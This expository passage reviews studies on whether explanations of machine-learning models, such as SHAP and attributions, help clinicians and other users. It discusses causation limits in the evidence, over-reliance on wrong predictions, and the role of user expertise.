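In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules, and those who viewed them more tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456). This doesn't show that the explanations increased satisfaction, because satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them. The study also did not check whether the nurses understood the explanations.

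*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions with rules and with counterfactuals, which show what change would alter the prediction. The 39 nurses and physicians in the study reported the largest gains in trust and understanding from attributions. These attributions came from integrated gradients, not LIME or SHAP. The model's high-risk predictions appeared correct for all five patients, so the extra trust was harmless here, but the study could not show whether attributions help clinicians notice when a model is wrong.

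Studies that measure decisions often test explanations as part of a whole system. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians diagnosed patients with and without an AI assistant that displayed feature importance. The assistant significantly raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In an earlier study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's predictions with SHAP explanations. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, nobody in that study saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone might have produced the whole improvement.

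### Over-reliance and why the task matters

Over-reliance means following a model even when it is wrong. Attributions do little to prevent it, because they explain the output whether or not it is correct. If the bank's classifier should have given our applicant 0.40 instead of 0.80, KernelSHAP's scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20 would still add up. To catch the mistake, a loan officer would need information that the model lacks, or to notice that the model uses a feature it shouldn't.

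The early experiments succeeded partly because the fault was easy to recognize. Anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and the same fault appeared in explanation after explanation. The fraud analysts had no such fault to find. They had to decide uncertain cases one at a time, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that they learned little from the explanations because the model relied on the same signals they did. The data scientists' task fell between these two, because a spike at age 38 is visible but someone has to investigate it to understand what it means.

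How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader's expertise. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Beginners may gain more because they have more to learn from the model, but they are also less able to notice its errors.

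Displaying a system's confidence in its advice can also cause over-reliance. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. When the system displayed high confidence, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and made less accurate diagnoses.

Changing how people review an AI system's suggestions may help more than changing the explanations. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, people often accepted wrong suggestions from an AI system unless the interface prompted them to think the case through.
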